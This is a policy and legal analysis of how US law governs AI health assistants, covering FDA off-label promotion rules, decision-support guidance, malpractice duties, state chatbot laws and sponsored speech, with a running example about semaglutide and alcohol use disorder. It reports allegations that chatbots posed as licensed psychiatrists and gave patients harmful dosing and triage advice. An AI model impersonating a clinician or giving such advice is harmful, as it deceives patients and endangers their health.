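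This argument is strong for semaglutide. Novo Nordisk earns enough from the drug to pay for a large trial in people with alcohol use disorder, and it would have less reason to run one if it could already advertise the results of trials with 48 and 108 participants. The argument is much weaker for old drugs that many companies sell as generics. A company that paid for a trial of such a drug would share any new sales with its competitors, so the trial may never happen, whatever the rules on promotion. Doctors then depend on publicly funded research.

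A second argument is that the maker profits from each extra prescription and often controls the evidence, so it can publish favorable trials and withhold the rest. Doctors grant patients' requests fairly often, which weakens the usual reply that a doctor still has to agree to the prescription. In a study by Mintzes and colleagues (2003), doctors in Vancouver and Sacramento granted about three quarters of requests for advertised drugs. They considered half of the resulting prescriptions only "possible" or "unlikely" choices for similar patients. The Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, overstated this study in a September 2025 fact sheet when it wrote that doctors are 17 times more likely to prescribe a drug that a patient specifically asks for. The 17 is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities, and it covers any new prescription, including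 for alternatives to the drug requested. Even so, a drug company's assistant that persuaded patients to ask about a new use could change prescribing without ever addressing a doctor.

The doctor, by contrast, has a duty to one patient. In the example, the doctor can check whether the patient takes insulin, ask how much they drink, and stop the treatment if it goes badly. But many off-label prescriptions have little evidence to support them. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) studied 160 common drugs and estimated that 21% of their use in 2001 was off-label. About 73% of that off-label use had little or no scientific backing.

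Off-label prescribing also seems to be less safe when the evidence for it is weak. Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 adults in Quebec and found that side effects serious enough to end treatment were 44% more common with off-label prescriptions than with approved ones. When strong evidence supported the off-label use, the rate was about the same as for approved uses. Doctors may have chosen riskier drugs for sicker patients, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this. Still, it is hard to defend doctors' freedom to prescribe off-label on the grounds that they use it well. A better defense is that labels change slowly and that some patients, such as children and people with rare diseases, often have no approved option.

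Stopping makers from promoting a use can also do harm. In January 1988, the Physicians' Health Study reported that aspirin had reduced first heart attacks by 47% among about 22,000 male doctors. The FDA soon told aspirin makers not to advertise this result, and critics have since argued that people died because of the ban. Later trials in older people found little benefit and more bleeding. In 2022, an expert panel that advises the US government recommended against starting aspirin at age 60 or over to prevent a first heart attack. The ban probably kept useful information from some people in 1988, but advertising would also have spread advice that doctors later withdrew for many others.

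Novo Nordisk's silence about the semaglutide trials probably does little harm to the patient in the example, because their doctor or another assistant can describe the trials. It would be more harmful if the company's assistant refused to discuss drinking at all, and the intended-use rule does not require that. The company may still tell the patient that FDA has approved other medicines for alcohol use disorder, or that stopping suddenly after heavy drinking can be dangerous.

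### What a maker may say about an unapproved use

FDA guidance describes some communications about unapproved uses that the agency does not intend to treat, on their own, as evidence of a new intended use. Guidance does not bind FDA or the courts, and in 2021 the agency declined requests to add these exceptions to the intended-use rule. It also declined to exempt all scientific exchange, because companies might then promote new uses based on incomplete or flawed data.

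The first exception covers answers to questions that the company did not prompt. FDA's December 2011 draft guidance, *Responding to Unsolicited Requests for Off-Label Information About Prescription Drugs and Medical Devices*, defines an unsolicited request as one from a person, such as a patient, who is completely independent of the company. If the question comes privately, the company may reply only to the person who asked and should keep to what they asked. The answer should be accurate, balanced and scientific in tone, and come from medical or scientific staff who are independent of sales and marketing. The company should enclose the approved label and a list of references, state that FDA has not approved the use, and keep a record of the exchange.

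If someone asks about an off-label use in public, such as on an internet forum, the company should give only its contact details. Citeline summarized this advice in its headline, *Off-Label Use Discussions Should Stay Off-line, FDA Draft Guidance Says*. FDA is concerned that a public answer reaches many people who never asked and may stay online after it is out of date.

An AI assistant can easily meet some of these conditions, such as attaching the label to every answer and keeping a complete record. Showing that the question was unsolicited is much harder, because Novo Nordisk would have built the chat window and invited patients to use it. If the window showed "Can Ozempic help with other conditions?" as a sample question, the company would have prompted the request. Many assistants also end their answers by offering more information. An assistant that explained Ozempic's effect on appetite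 and then offered to discuss cravings for alcohol would have solicited the patient's next question, as a sales representative might.

It is also unclear whether the conversation is private. Only one patient sees each answer, but anyone can ask the same question and get much the same reply. When FDA wrote the draft, a company's staff had to answer each private request, which limited how many people the company could reach. A model can answer a million people with no medical staff involved in any particular answer. A cautious company would have the assistant say that alcohol use disorder is not an approved use and give contact details for the company's medical information department.

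The second exception, which FDA finalized in January 2025, lets companies approach health professionals without waiting for a question. Under *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses of Approved/Cleared Medical Products*, a company may share journal articles, clinical guidelines and its own presentations of published studies. The studies must be scientifically sound, and the company should disclose their limitations, state that FDA has not approved the use, and include the approved label. It should keep this material separate from its advertising and avoid persuasive techniques such as celebrity endorsements.

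Novo Nordisk could probably use this exception to send the Copenhagen trial to the patient's doctor, but not to the patient. FDA limited the exception to professionals who make treatment decisions, because they have the training to judge a study's weaknesses. A public assistant usually can't tell who is typing, and anyone can tick a box that says "I am a health professional." The company could put a separate assistant behind a login that checks medical licenses. The model would write a new summary each time, and the company would have to make sure that every summary matched the published study and included the disclosures.

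### FDA's advertising enforcement since September 2025

When FDA objects to a drug promotion, it usually sends the company a letter. It uses an untitled letter to describe a violation and ask the company to stop. A warning letter is more serious and often comes before legal action. Both contain allegations that no court has tested.

On September 9, 2025, the FDA announced that it was sending drug companies thousands of letters telling them to remove misleading advertisements, and about 100 cease-and-desist letters. The agency also said it would write a rule to end a 1997 arrangement that lets broadcast advertisements mention only a drug's major risks and refer viewers elsewhere for the rest. By its own count, it had sent drug companies one warning letter in 2023 and none in 2024.

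That first wave was by far the largest. Covington & Burling's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities 2025 Year in Review* (2026) counts more than 50 warning letters and more than 50 untitled letters from FDA's drug center in the third quarter of 2025, but only four untitled letters from its Office of Prescription Drug Promotion in the fourth. In March 2026, Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2026) estimated that the office was on track to exceed 50 letters for the year, compared with five in 2024. The actual pace was somewhat slower, as the office posted ten letters in the first quarter, according to Covington & Burling's first-quarter update (2026), and ten more in the second.

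Most of these letters concern exaggerated benefits or missing risks, but some involve unapproved uses. Covington & Burling's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) for the second quarter describes two emails for Sucraid, a treatment for a rare enzyme deficiency. The emails asked doctors whether they had patients with symptoms like those of irritable bowel syndrome (IBS). FDA objected that the emails implied, without saying so, that Sucraid treats IBS. The approved use appeared in small print at the bottom, but FDA did not think this corrected the impression. FDA could make the same objection to an assistant that discussed Ozempic and alcohol cravings at length and added a line about type 2 diabetes at the end.

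FDA has applied its rules to many kinds of material, including an exhibition panel, a chief executive's social media post and promotional backgrounds for Microsoft Teams video calls, according to summaries by Covington & Burling. RAPS reports that FDA sent Arcutis an untitled letter about a Good Morning America segment in which the company's spokesperson, the gymnast Simone Biles, described the benefits of the skin drug Zoryve without mentioning its risks. FDA would probably apply its rules to a company's own chatbot too.

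FDA has targeted semaglutide in particular, mainly because companies sell compounded versions, which pharmacies mix themselves and FDA does not approve. One of the September 2025 letters went to the telehealth company Hims. PBS's *FDA takes aim at telehealth companies for promoting unofficial weight-loss drug dupes* describes this as FDA's first attempt to police such online platforms directly. FDA announced letters to 30 more telehealth companies in March 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports another 25 in June. FDA's main complaint was that the companies presented compounded drugs as equivalent to approved ones, not that they promoted semaglutide for alcohol use disorder.

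HHS listed "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions" among its targets in the September 2025 fact sheet. But as of early December 2026, FDA appears to have published no letter objecting to what a drug company's chatbot told a user, or citing AI-generated text as the reason a drug was misbranded. The closest letters concern medical devices and claims about AI. In August 2025, FDA warned the maker of SeniorLife.AI, a mobile app registered as equipment for measuring exercise, because its website claimed the app could detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Arnall Golden Gregory's *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?* attributes an August 2025 warning about health software largely to the maker's references to AI. State officials have been more concerned with AI-generated advertising. Drug Discovery and Development reports that 35 state attorneys general complained to Meta in December 2025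 about deceptive, AI-generated advertisements for weight-loss products.

The lack of a letter does not mean that FDA considers chatbots acceptable. FDA can review a television advertisement by watching it, and it already uses AI to look for misleading ones. To review an assistant, FDA would have to ask it many questions or obtain the company's records of real conversations. Companies must also send FDA their promotional material when they first use it, and the agency cited BioCorRx and Sprout for failing to submit a web page and a social media post. If an assistant's answers count as promotion, a company could submit pre-written replies as usual, but not answers that the model has yet to write.

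## Which limits apply when a hospital or a consumer app deploys the model?

An assistant deployed by a hospital or consumer app can be a medical device, and companies cannot legally sell many kinds of device until the FDA has reviewed them. State law adds duties for those who treat patients and penalties for those who falsely claim to be licensed. The rules on misbranded drugs rarely affect what these assistants say about semaglutide, because hospitals do not manufacture it and most health apps do not sell it.

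### When an assistant is a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, whatever the underlying technology. If a hospital ran two programs on the same model, one to book appointments and one to diagnose patients, only the second would be a device.

In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software for health professionals. Covington lists four conditions the software must meet. The table applies them to one answer that describes the Copenhagen trial of semaglutide, names the three approved medicines for alcohol use disorder, and suggests which of the four drugs might suit the patient.

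| Condition for the exemption | Answer shown to a doctor | Same answer shown to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not analyze medical images, or signals from lab devices or sensors | Yes | Yes |
| It displays or analyzes medical information | Yes | Yes |
| It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Yes | No |
| The professional can review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on the software | Yes, if it shows its sources and the patient data it used | No, because no professional reviews it |

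The same hospital could therefore have an exempt tool on its doctors' screens and a possible medical device in its patient portal, even if both use the same model and system prompt. The exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor can catch a bad recommendation that a patient would often miss. But a hurried doctor may check nothing, and a patient who has had diabetes for twenty years may know a lot about insulin.

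None of the four conditions mentions the deployer. Novo Nordisk, a hospital and an app company could all offer exempt software to doctors, although Novo Nordisk would still have to follow the rules on promoting its drugs. Who the deployer is matters more in a related FDA rule, which excuses licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers when they make a device solely for use in their own practice. It is unclear how far a large hospital that configures its own assistant could rely on that rule.

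Software must have a medical purpose to be a device, so an assistant that fails the conditions is not automatically one. An assistant that reads a patient's record and tells them which drug to take would probably qualify, but a page that explains what semaglutide is would not.

### FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support

On January 6, 2026, FDA revised its guidance on the exemption. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer doctors a list of options, even if only one made medical sense. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Covington's example is software that suggests a specific FDA-approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history. FDA still considers such software a device, so it could decide to enforce the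 rules without a change in the law.

The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". In the semaglutide example, doctors can choose among three approved medicines for alcohol use disorder, so an assistant that recommended only semaglutide would be hard to defend under this policy. Listing the alternatives would be safer and would also be better medical practice.

FDA kept its restriction on urgent decisions but now bases it on a different condition, reasoning that a doctor who must act within minutes has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. If the patient arrived shaking and confused after suddenly stopping drinking, an assistant designed to guide the emergency team would probably be a device, even if only professionals used it. FDA did not say when a decision becomes time-critical.

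The guidance also stresses that recommendations should rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A hospital can have its assistant search a library of guidelines and cite what it finds, but the language model may also draw on its training, and its explanation may not match what produced the recommendation. Covington notes that FDA did not explain how generative AI could meet the four conditions.

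FDA also left out tools for patients. Drafts before 2022 proposed leniency for some patient decision support, but FDA dropped the proposal in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026. A company that wants to offer patients a symptom checker or health chatbot has to use older policies on medical apps to work out how its product is regulated.

### UpDoc, a cleared assistant for patients

The FDA has reviewed at least one conversational assistant for patients. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc (K253281) as a drug dose calculator cleared on December 23, 2025. In a 510(k) review, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. UpDoc's maker announced the clearance on June 25, 2026. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company described UpDoc as the first cleared software device with patient-facing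 large language models.

Some press reports conflict with this. MedTech Dive reported that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. In August 2026, it said only that most of the authorized devices do not use generative AI. The confusion may arise because FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but never generative AI or a language model. UpDoc's clearance is certain, but the public evidence that it contains a language model comes from the company.

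UpDoc is prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A health professional first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets, the formula for adjusting the dose, and what to do about non-emergency low or high blood sugar. The patient then reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software uses the professional's settings to compute the next dose. FDA's summary requires later changes to keep the dosing logic "deterministic", so the same inputs will always give the same dose. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, infers in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* that a language model handles the conversation and passes structured facts to the fixed dosing rules.

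This design avoids the main weakness of a system prompt, which is that a model may not follow it. If the rules cap a dose at 40 units, nothing said in a conversation can make the software compute 50. But the design also makes the product narrow. UpDoc's clearance covers insulin instructions, so a question about semaglutide and alcohol would fall outside it. The clearance is also weak evidence that language models give good medical advice, because FDA relied on usability tests and software documentation rather than a clinical study.

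### What a hospital owes its patients

A hospital's doctors must also meet the standard of care. A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the clinician fell below this standard and that this caused an injury. If a doctor prescribed semaglutide on an assistant's advice without noticing that the patient took insulin, the doctor could not escape liability by blaming the software, although the hospital might have its own claim against the supplier.

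Hospitals are usually liable for the negligence of their employees, and in many states for their own negligence as institutions. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost part of his leg after a doctor fitted his cast badly. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly because its staff had not monitored the leg properly or called in a specialist. By analogy, a patient could argue that a hospital was negligent if it put an AI assistant in its patient portal without testing whether the assistant recognized alcohol withdrawal.

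How malpractice law applies is less clear when the assistant answers a patient and no clinician sees the exchange. A court might treat a claim against the hospital as malpractice or as ordinary negligence in choosing and supervising a product. The distinction matters because many states cap malpractice damages or require an expert's statement before a malpractice suit can proceed. In either case, the hospital's system prompt would be useful evidence, and an instruction to keep patients away from the emergency department to save money would be very damaging to the hospital's defense.

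These duties can require a hospital to say more, whereas the rules on off-label promotion push a drug company to say less. Doctors generally have to tell patients about the reasonable alternatives to a treatment. Novo Nordisk's assistant can safely decline to discuss whether semaglutide reduces drinking, but if the hospital's assistant had information that a patient was drinking heavily and neither mentioned approved medicines nor alerted a clinician, that failure could be negligent.

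### Wellness apps and general chatbots

Consumer apps often avoid device regulation by presenting themselves as wellness products. FDA's general wellness policy, which it also revised in January 2026, covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. These products may mention a chronic disease only to say that healthy habits can help people reduce its risk or live well with it. An app that helps people drink less to sleep better could probably qualify, but one that claims to treat alcohol use disorder could not. FDA reviewed reSET, a prescription app that delivers behavioral therapy for substance use disorders, before allowing its sale in 2017.

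Some functions fall between these two groups. They may be devices, but FDA chooses not to regulate them because they carry little risk. One example in the agency's policy on medical apps is software that warns people with an addiction when they approach a place where they might relapse. Advice about a prescription drug is harder to fit into either group. An app that told the patient to raise their Ozempic dose would be directing treatment, even if its app store page described it as a wellness product.

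General chatbots such as ChatGPT are a harder case because their makers offer them for almost any purpose. As of early December 2026, FDA appears to have taken no public enforcement action against one for giving medical advice, though this may reflect its priorities more than a view of the law. The companies tell users not to rely on their chatbots for diagnosis, which helps them argue that they do not intend a medical use. But FDA can look beyond what a company says it intends, and a health purpose is harder to deny for a product called ChatGPT Health.

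Consumer protection law applies whether or not an app is a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, and expects companies to have scientific evidence for claims about health. In 2024, it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. An app that advertised "doctor-level advice about Ozempic" would run a similar risk. Consumer protection law offers less help to a patient who gets one bad answer from an app that made no promises.

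Companies can also mislead hospitals. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarized patients' records, and in 2024 it settled allegations by the Texas attorney general that it had exaggerated the software's accuracy. The company denied wrongdoing.

### Lawsuits over chatbots that act like doctors

In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a platform where users create chatbot characters. *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* (Athni, 2026) describes the complaint's main example, a character called Emilie. The state alleges that Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a made-up Pennsylvania license number and said it could assess whether medication might help a depressed patient.

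Pennsylvania relies on its Medical Practice Act, which has no provisions specific to AI. The Act covers people who falsely present themselves as licensed doctors, and it lets the state seek a court order without showing that anyone was harmed. The state sued the company, not the user who created Emilie. A character description works much like a system prompt, so the suit tests whether the company that runs a model is responsible for a role that someone else wrote. The company could argue that everyone knows the characters are fictional, but that defense is weaker when a character gives a license number to someone describing symptoms of depression.

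Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. It allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and not to consider the condition serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. The complaint says ChatGPT also told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". Hours after that, on July 13, 2025, he nearly died when blood clots reached his lungs. His doctors thought immobility was the likely cause.

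According to the complaint, in October 2024 ChatGPT answered a question about numbness in his thigh with possible causes and advice to consult a health professional, but by early 2025 it was offering a personal treatment plan. The complaint also describes disclaimers becoming rarer as the conversations grew longer.

Winters makes several claims, including failure to warn and unfair competition. One claim relies on California's ban on practicing medicine without a license. In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence if the violation causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent to someone it was meant to protect. OpenAI would then have to show that it took reasonable care. Winters makes the same argument using section 4999.9 of the Business and Professions Code, which forbids AI systems to imply that a licensed professional is providing their advice.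 That argument looks weaker because the section took effect on January 1, 2026, more than five months after Winters fell ill.

The unlicensed-practice theory would also reach far beyond this case, because a ban on unlicensed medicine applies to good advice as well as bad. If personalized answers count as practicing medicine, an app that correctly warned the patient about semaglutide, insulin and alcohol might be breaking the law too. A court could avoid this result by focusing on whether OpenAI designed and tested the product carefully. The court would also have to consider free-speech objections to applying licensing laws to a model's answers.

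OpenAI's spokesperson said ChatGPT is not designed to replace a healthcare provider, according to a CBS News report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). This statement may help OpenAI show that it did not intend people to use ChatGPT that way, but it does not settle whether the company should have foreseen that they would.

Other plaintiffs have made similar claims against OpenAI:

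- In a suit over a fatal overdose, the complaint says that ChatGPT suggested drugs and doses to a user named Sam, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.
- David Rosenthal, from Washington state, alleges that it helped him choose medications and doses before he entered hospital with mental health problems, as CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports.
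- Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say it designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

These are allegations, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot practiced medicine in any of these cases or in Pennsylvania's. In each California suit, OpenAI both trained and deployed the model, so a ruling against OpenAI might not show how a court would divide responsibility between a model developer and a separate hospital or app company.

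### State chatbot laws and Utah's pilot

Several states have passed laws against chatbots that pose as professionals. California's section 4999.9 (AB 489) applies to whoever "develops or deploys" the system, so both the model developer and an app company could be liable. The law covers advertising as well as what the assistant says. Tennessee forbids AI systems to present themselves as licensed mental health professionals and treats violations as deceptive trade practices. Oregon allows only humans to use the title of nurse.

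These laws restrict what an assistant implies about itself and mostly do not restrict its medical content. In California, an app could discuss semaglutide and alcohol in detail without violating section 4999.9, as long as nothing suggested that a licensed person was giving the advice. Illinois went further in 2025 and banned AI from providing therapy, even in an honestly labeled app, though licensed therapists may still use AI for limited tasks such as paperwork.

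Utah has instead let AI do some of a doctor's work under supervision. In January 2026, it began a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. Athni notes that the company markets its product as an AI doctor while stating that it is unlicensed and does not practice medicine. The state's medical licensing board objected that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgment, such as about side effects and new reasons not to take the drug. It recommended suspending the pilot pending a review.

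The board's objection is stronger for some drugs than for others. Renewing a mild skin cream without a fresh assessment would usually do little harm. But unless the software checks, it could renew Ozempic without detecting that the patient has started insulin or is drinking heavily. State permission does not exempt a company from federal device law, so a pilot that Utah allows could still need FDA clearance.

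Congress has not settled the matter, but a House bill, the CHATBOT Act, would ban AI systems nationwide from impersonating licensed professionals. The Trump administration has directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

### FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper FDA published on August 18, 2026, says that it is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. It is still the clearest indication of how FDA might regulate a health assistant.

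FDA suggests judging risk on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts. It runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to taking action under supervision and finally acting alone. The second measures how badly a wrong output could hurt someone who relied on it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of FDA's examples:

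- A cardiovascular risk score is information that doesn't direct anyone to act.
- Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department carries a high risk, and so does telling a patient how to adjust their long-acting insulin.
- Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep infection ranks below software that by itself starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

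On these scales, a summary of the Copenhagen trial would rank low. Telling the patient to raise their Ozempic dose would rank much higher, particularly if they also took insulin. The same assistant could give both answers a minute apart, which is why the FDA wants to consider how whole conversations are likely to develop.

FDA is also considering whether to treat tools for patients as riskier than the same tools for professionals. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to the decision-support exemption, which likewise depends on whether the user can judge the software's advice. FDA also asks whether to treat tools for generalist doctors as riskier than tools for specialists, because generalists may be less able to spot a mistake.

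Many assistants end their answers with "talk to your doctor". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that FDA does not think this necessarily makes an answer less directive. That depends on how specific, personal and action-oriented the answer is. An assistant might tell a patient, "People in your situation usually move up to 1 mg after four weeks. Talk to your doctor." This avoids the words "should" and "recommend", but it gives the patient a dose and a date, which they may act on before the next appointment. If the answer instead gave no dose and told the patient to call their doctor before changing anything, the referral would be the advice.

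Sending everyone to a doctor can also cause harm. FDA counts unnecessary referrals as a harm because they cost money, cause anxiety and can teach people to ignore warnings. Its proposed tests would also count refusing a question the assistant should answer as a failure, so a hospital could not pass simply by writing a very restrictive system prompt.

According to Hall Render, FDA has suggested evaluating the product as the company configures it for use, not the underlying model alone. A hospital's assistant and a consumer app built on the same model could therefore get different evaluation results, because their system prompts, data sources and users differ. Each would first go through standardized tests of medical knowledge and safety, then testing in realistic conditions. The second stage might involve running the assistant alongside normal care without showing anyone its answers, or a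 clinical trial if the risk were high enough.

The model developer would have a smaller, voluntary role. It could send the FDA a confidential file on the model's training, known failures and planned updates, which deployers could cite in their own applications. Submitting the file would not get the model approved for any medical use. A deployer seeking clearance would still have to show that its product was safe, and would need a way to notice when the developer changed the underlying model.

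Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA paper does not say which generative AI functions are devices. That is often the most important question for an app company, since the two scales apply only to devices. Covington also warns that formal policy could take months or years. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in general in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

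### Responses to FDA's paper

The FDA had received more than 500 responses by the end of the comment period, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association, the largest US organization of doctors, wants regulation that is proportionate to risk, protects patients and leaves room for responsible innovation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supports the two scales, but wants the FDA not to apply them to software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

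Companies also care about when they must produce their evidence. FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored it closely afterward. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a model that may soon change, and that early studies can bankrupt small companies. Innolitics earns its money from such companies, but its point about changing models is sound. Under this approach, patients would encounter some errors before anyone found them, so the case for requiring evidence before launch is stronger for advice about insulin than for advice about poison ivy.

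Hospitals and doctors are more concerned about liability. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is good when a hospital buys a finished product and cannot see the system prompt or the test results, but much weaker when the hospital writes the system prompt, connects the assistant to its own records and decides which patients may use it. An error in the semaglutide example might then come from a medication list that the hospital failed to update and that the model developer could not see or test.

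## Who counts as the speaker when a drug company pays for an assistant it does not run?

If the law limited only what a drug company's own assistant could say, the company could avoid the limit by funding someone else's assistant. Novo Nordisk might refuse to discuss semaglutide and alcohol on its own website while paying an app company whose assistant describes the Copenhagen trial to anyone who asks. US drug law partly prevents this by treating some statements by other organizations as the manufacturer's. Whether a statement counts as the manufacturer's depends more on how far the manufacturer influences the content than on how much it pays.

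### How the law attributes speech to a manufacturer

The advertising provisions of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act cover material that a drug's manufacturer has "issued or caused to be issued", so they still apply when a company hires someone else to publish its claims. FDA explained how it applies this idea to online material in *Fulfilling Regulatory Requirements for Postmarketing Submissions of Interactive Promotional Media* (2014), a draft guidance about which material companies must send to the agency. Like FDA's other guidance, the draft is not binding, and FDA wrote it with blogs and social networks in mind.

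Under the draft, a company is responsible for promotion of its drug if the company, or anyone acting on its behalf, controls or influences that promotion even in part. A company with the right to preview or edit a website's content is responsible for that content, apparently even if it never uses the right. It is also responsible for what its employees and paid agents write, such as a sales representative's comments on an independent forum. But if the company only gives money, for instance through an unrestricted educational grant, it is not responsible for what the recipient publishes.

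A company that supplies an advertisement to an independent site and has no say in where it appears must submit only the advertisement to FDA. If the company suggests a position, it must also submit the surrounding pages so that FDA can see the context. FDA could use those pages to judge what the advertisement implies, but submitting them does not make the company their author.

FDA also had to decide who was responsible for posts by members of the public. According to AgencyIQ's *FDA gives companies leeway to go after misinformation, but not free reign*, another 2014 draft described a statement as independent if it was neither produced by or for the company nor "prompted by the firm in any particular". A patient's comment on Novo Nordisk's message board would usually be independent in this sense, but an answer from the company's own assistant would not, because the company chose the model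 and wrote its instructions.

Drug makers objected to the influence test. Pink Sheet's *Website "Influence" Shouldn't Make Firms Responsible For Content* (2014) reports that the trade groups PhRMA and BIO wanted companies to submit only content they controlled. Their objection has some merit, because FDA's wording could cover a company that merely told an app's owner about a wrong dose. But a test based only on control would be easy to evade, because a sponsor that pays most of an app's costs may get the answers it wants without giving an order.

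FDA has a more detailed test for doctors' continuing education, which drug companies often fund. Its 1997 guidance on industry-supported scientific and educational activities lists twelve factors, including who controls the content and chooses the speakers, whether the audience learns about the funding, whether the program concentrates on a single product, and whether the organizer also works on the sponsor's marketing. For a sponsored assistant, FDA could similarly ask who writes the system prompt and selects the sources, whether the assistant names its funder, and whether it covers naltrexone as fully as semaglutide.

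### FDA's letters to Lilly about television interviews

A dispute between FDA and Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk's main rival in weight-loss drugs, shows how hard it can be to decide who is speaking, even without AI. On September 9, 2025, as part of a wider crackdown on advertising, FDA sent Lilly three warning letters about tirzepatide, which Lilly sells as Zepbound for obesity and Mounjaro for diabetes. The first, *Eli Lilly and Company* (2025), concerned an interview with two Lilly employees on an Oklahoma television station's website. One of them recommended Zepbound and said patients could get it through LillyDirect, Lilly's self-pay pharmacy service, but nobody mentioned the drug's risks. A second letter, also titled *Eli Lilly and Company* (2025), made the same complaint about an interview the two employees gave to a station in Dayton, Ohio. FDA treated both videos as Lilly's own promotion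 and accused the company of misbranding Zepbound.

Bloomberg Law's *Oprah, Morgan Freeman in Crosshairs of FDA Drug Ad Crackdown* (2025) quotes Lilly's reply that the interviews "were not advertisements, and Lilly had no editorial control over them". This defense is weaker for the Oklahoma video, which opened with a statement that Lilly had sponsored the segment. FDA mentions no such statement in its letter about the Ohio video. Editorial control may not settle either case, because Lilly's employees chose what to say about its drug even though the stations decided what to publish. Under the 2014 draft, a company is responsible for its employees' promotional statements. FDA did not explain in the letters why it attributed the interviews to Lilly.

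The third letter, FDA's *Eli Lilly and Company* (2025) on an Oprah Winfrey special, went further. ABC broadcast the program about weight-loss drugs in March 2024. Two of the doctors on it were paid consultants to Lilly. FDA called them the company's representatives and objected when one of them said that side effects had been "overhyped". It did not call another clinician on the program, who had no ties to Lilly, a representative. Novo Nordisk, which FDA also warned about the program, told Bloomberg that it had not placed, requested, sponsored or controlled the special and that its employee had attended only as an invited guest.

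FDA's approach to the consultants is debatable. One consultant said on the program that his work for drug companies included educational materials and clinical trials. If any payment makes a doctor a company's representative, the company could be responsible for opinions it never asked for. But a company that pays doctors who already like its drug can get favorable publicity without giving them a script.

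FDA could separate the program's speakers and ask who paid each one, but an assistant's answers can't be divided that way. If Novo Nordisk paid for part of an app company's system prompt, the model would still write each answer as a whole, and nobody could reliably tell which sentences came from Novo Nordisk's part. Investigators would have to compare answers with and without that part, or infer Novo Nordisk's influence from contracts and emails.

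### Who pays for assistants in 2026

OpenEvidence is an assistant that answers doctors' clinical questions using medical journals and guidelines. It is free to health professionals registered in the United States and is funded by advertising and venture capital, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*. The company, not its advertisers, runs the assistant and sets its instructions. OpenEvidence (2024) tells users that its answers and advertisements come from "fully unconnected systems", that it clearly marks the advertisements, and that advertisers cannot influence the answers. Doctors can't verify this because they can't inspect the system prompt.

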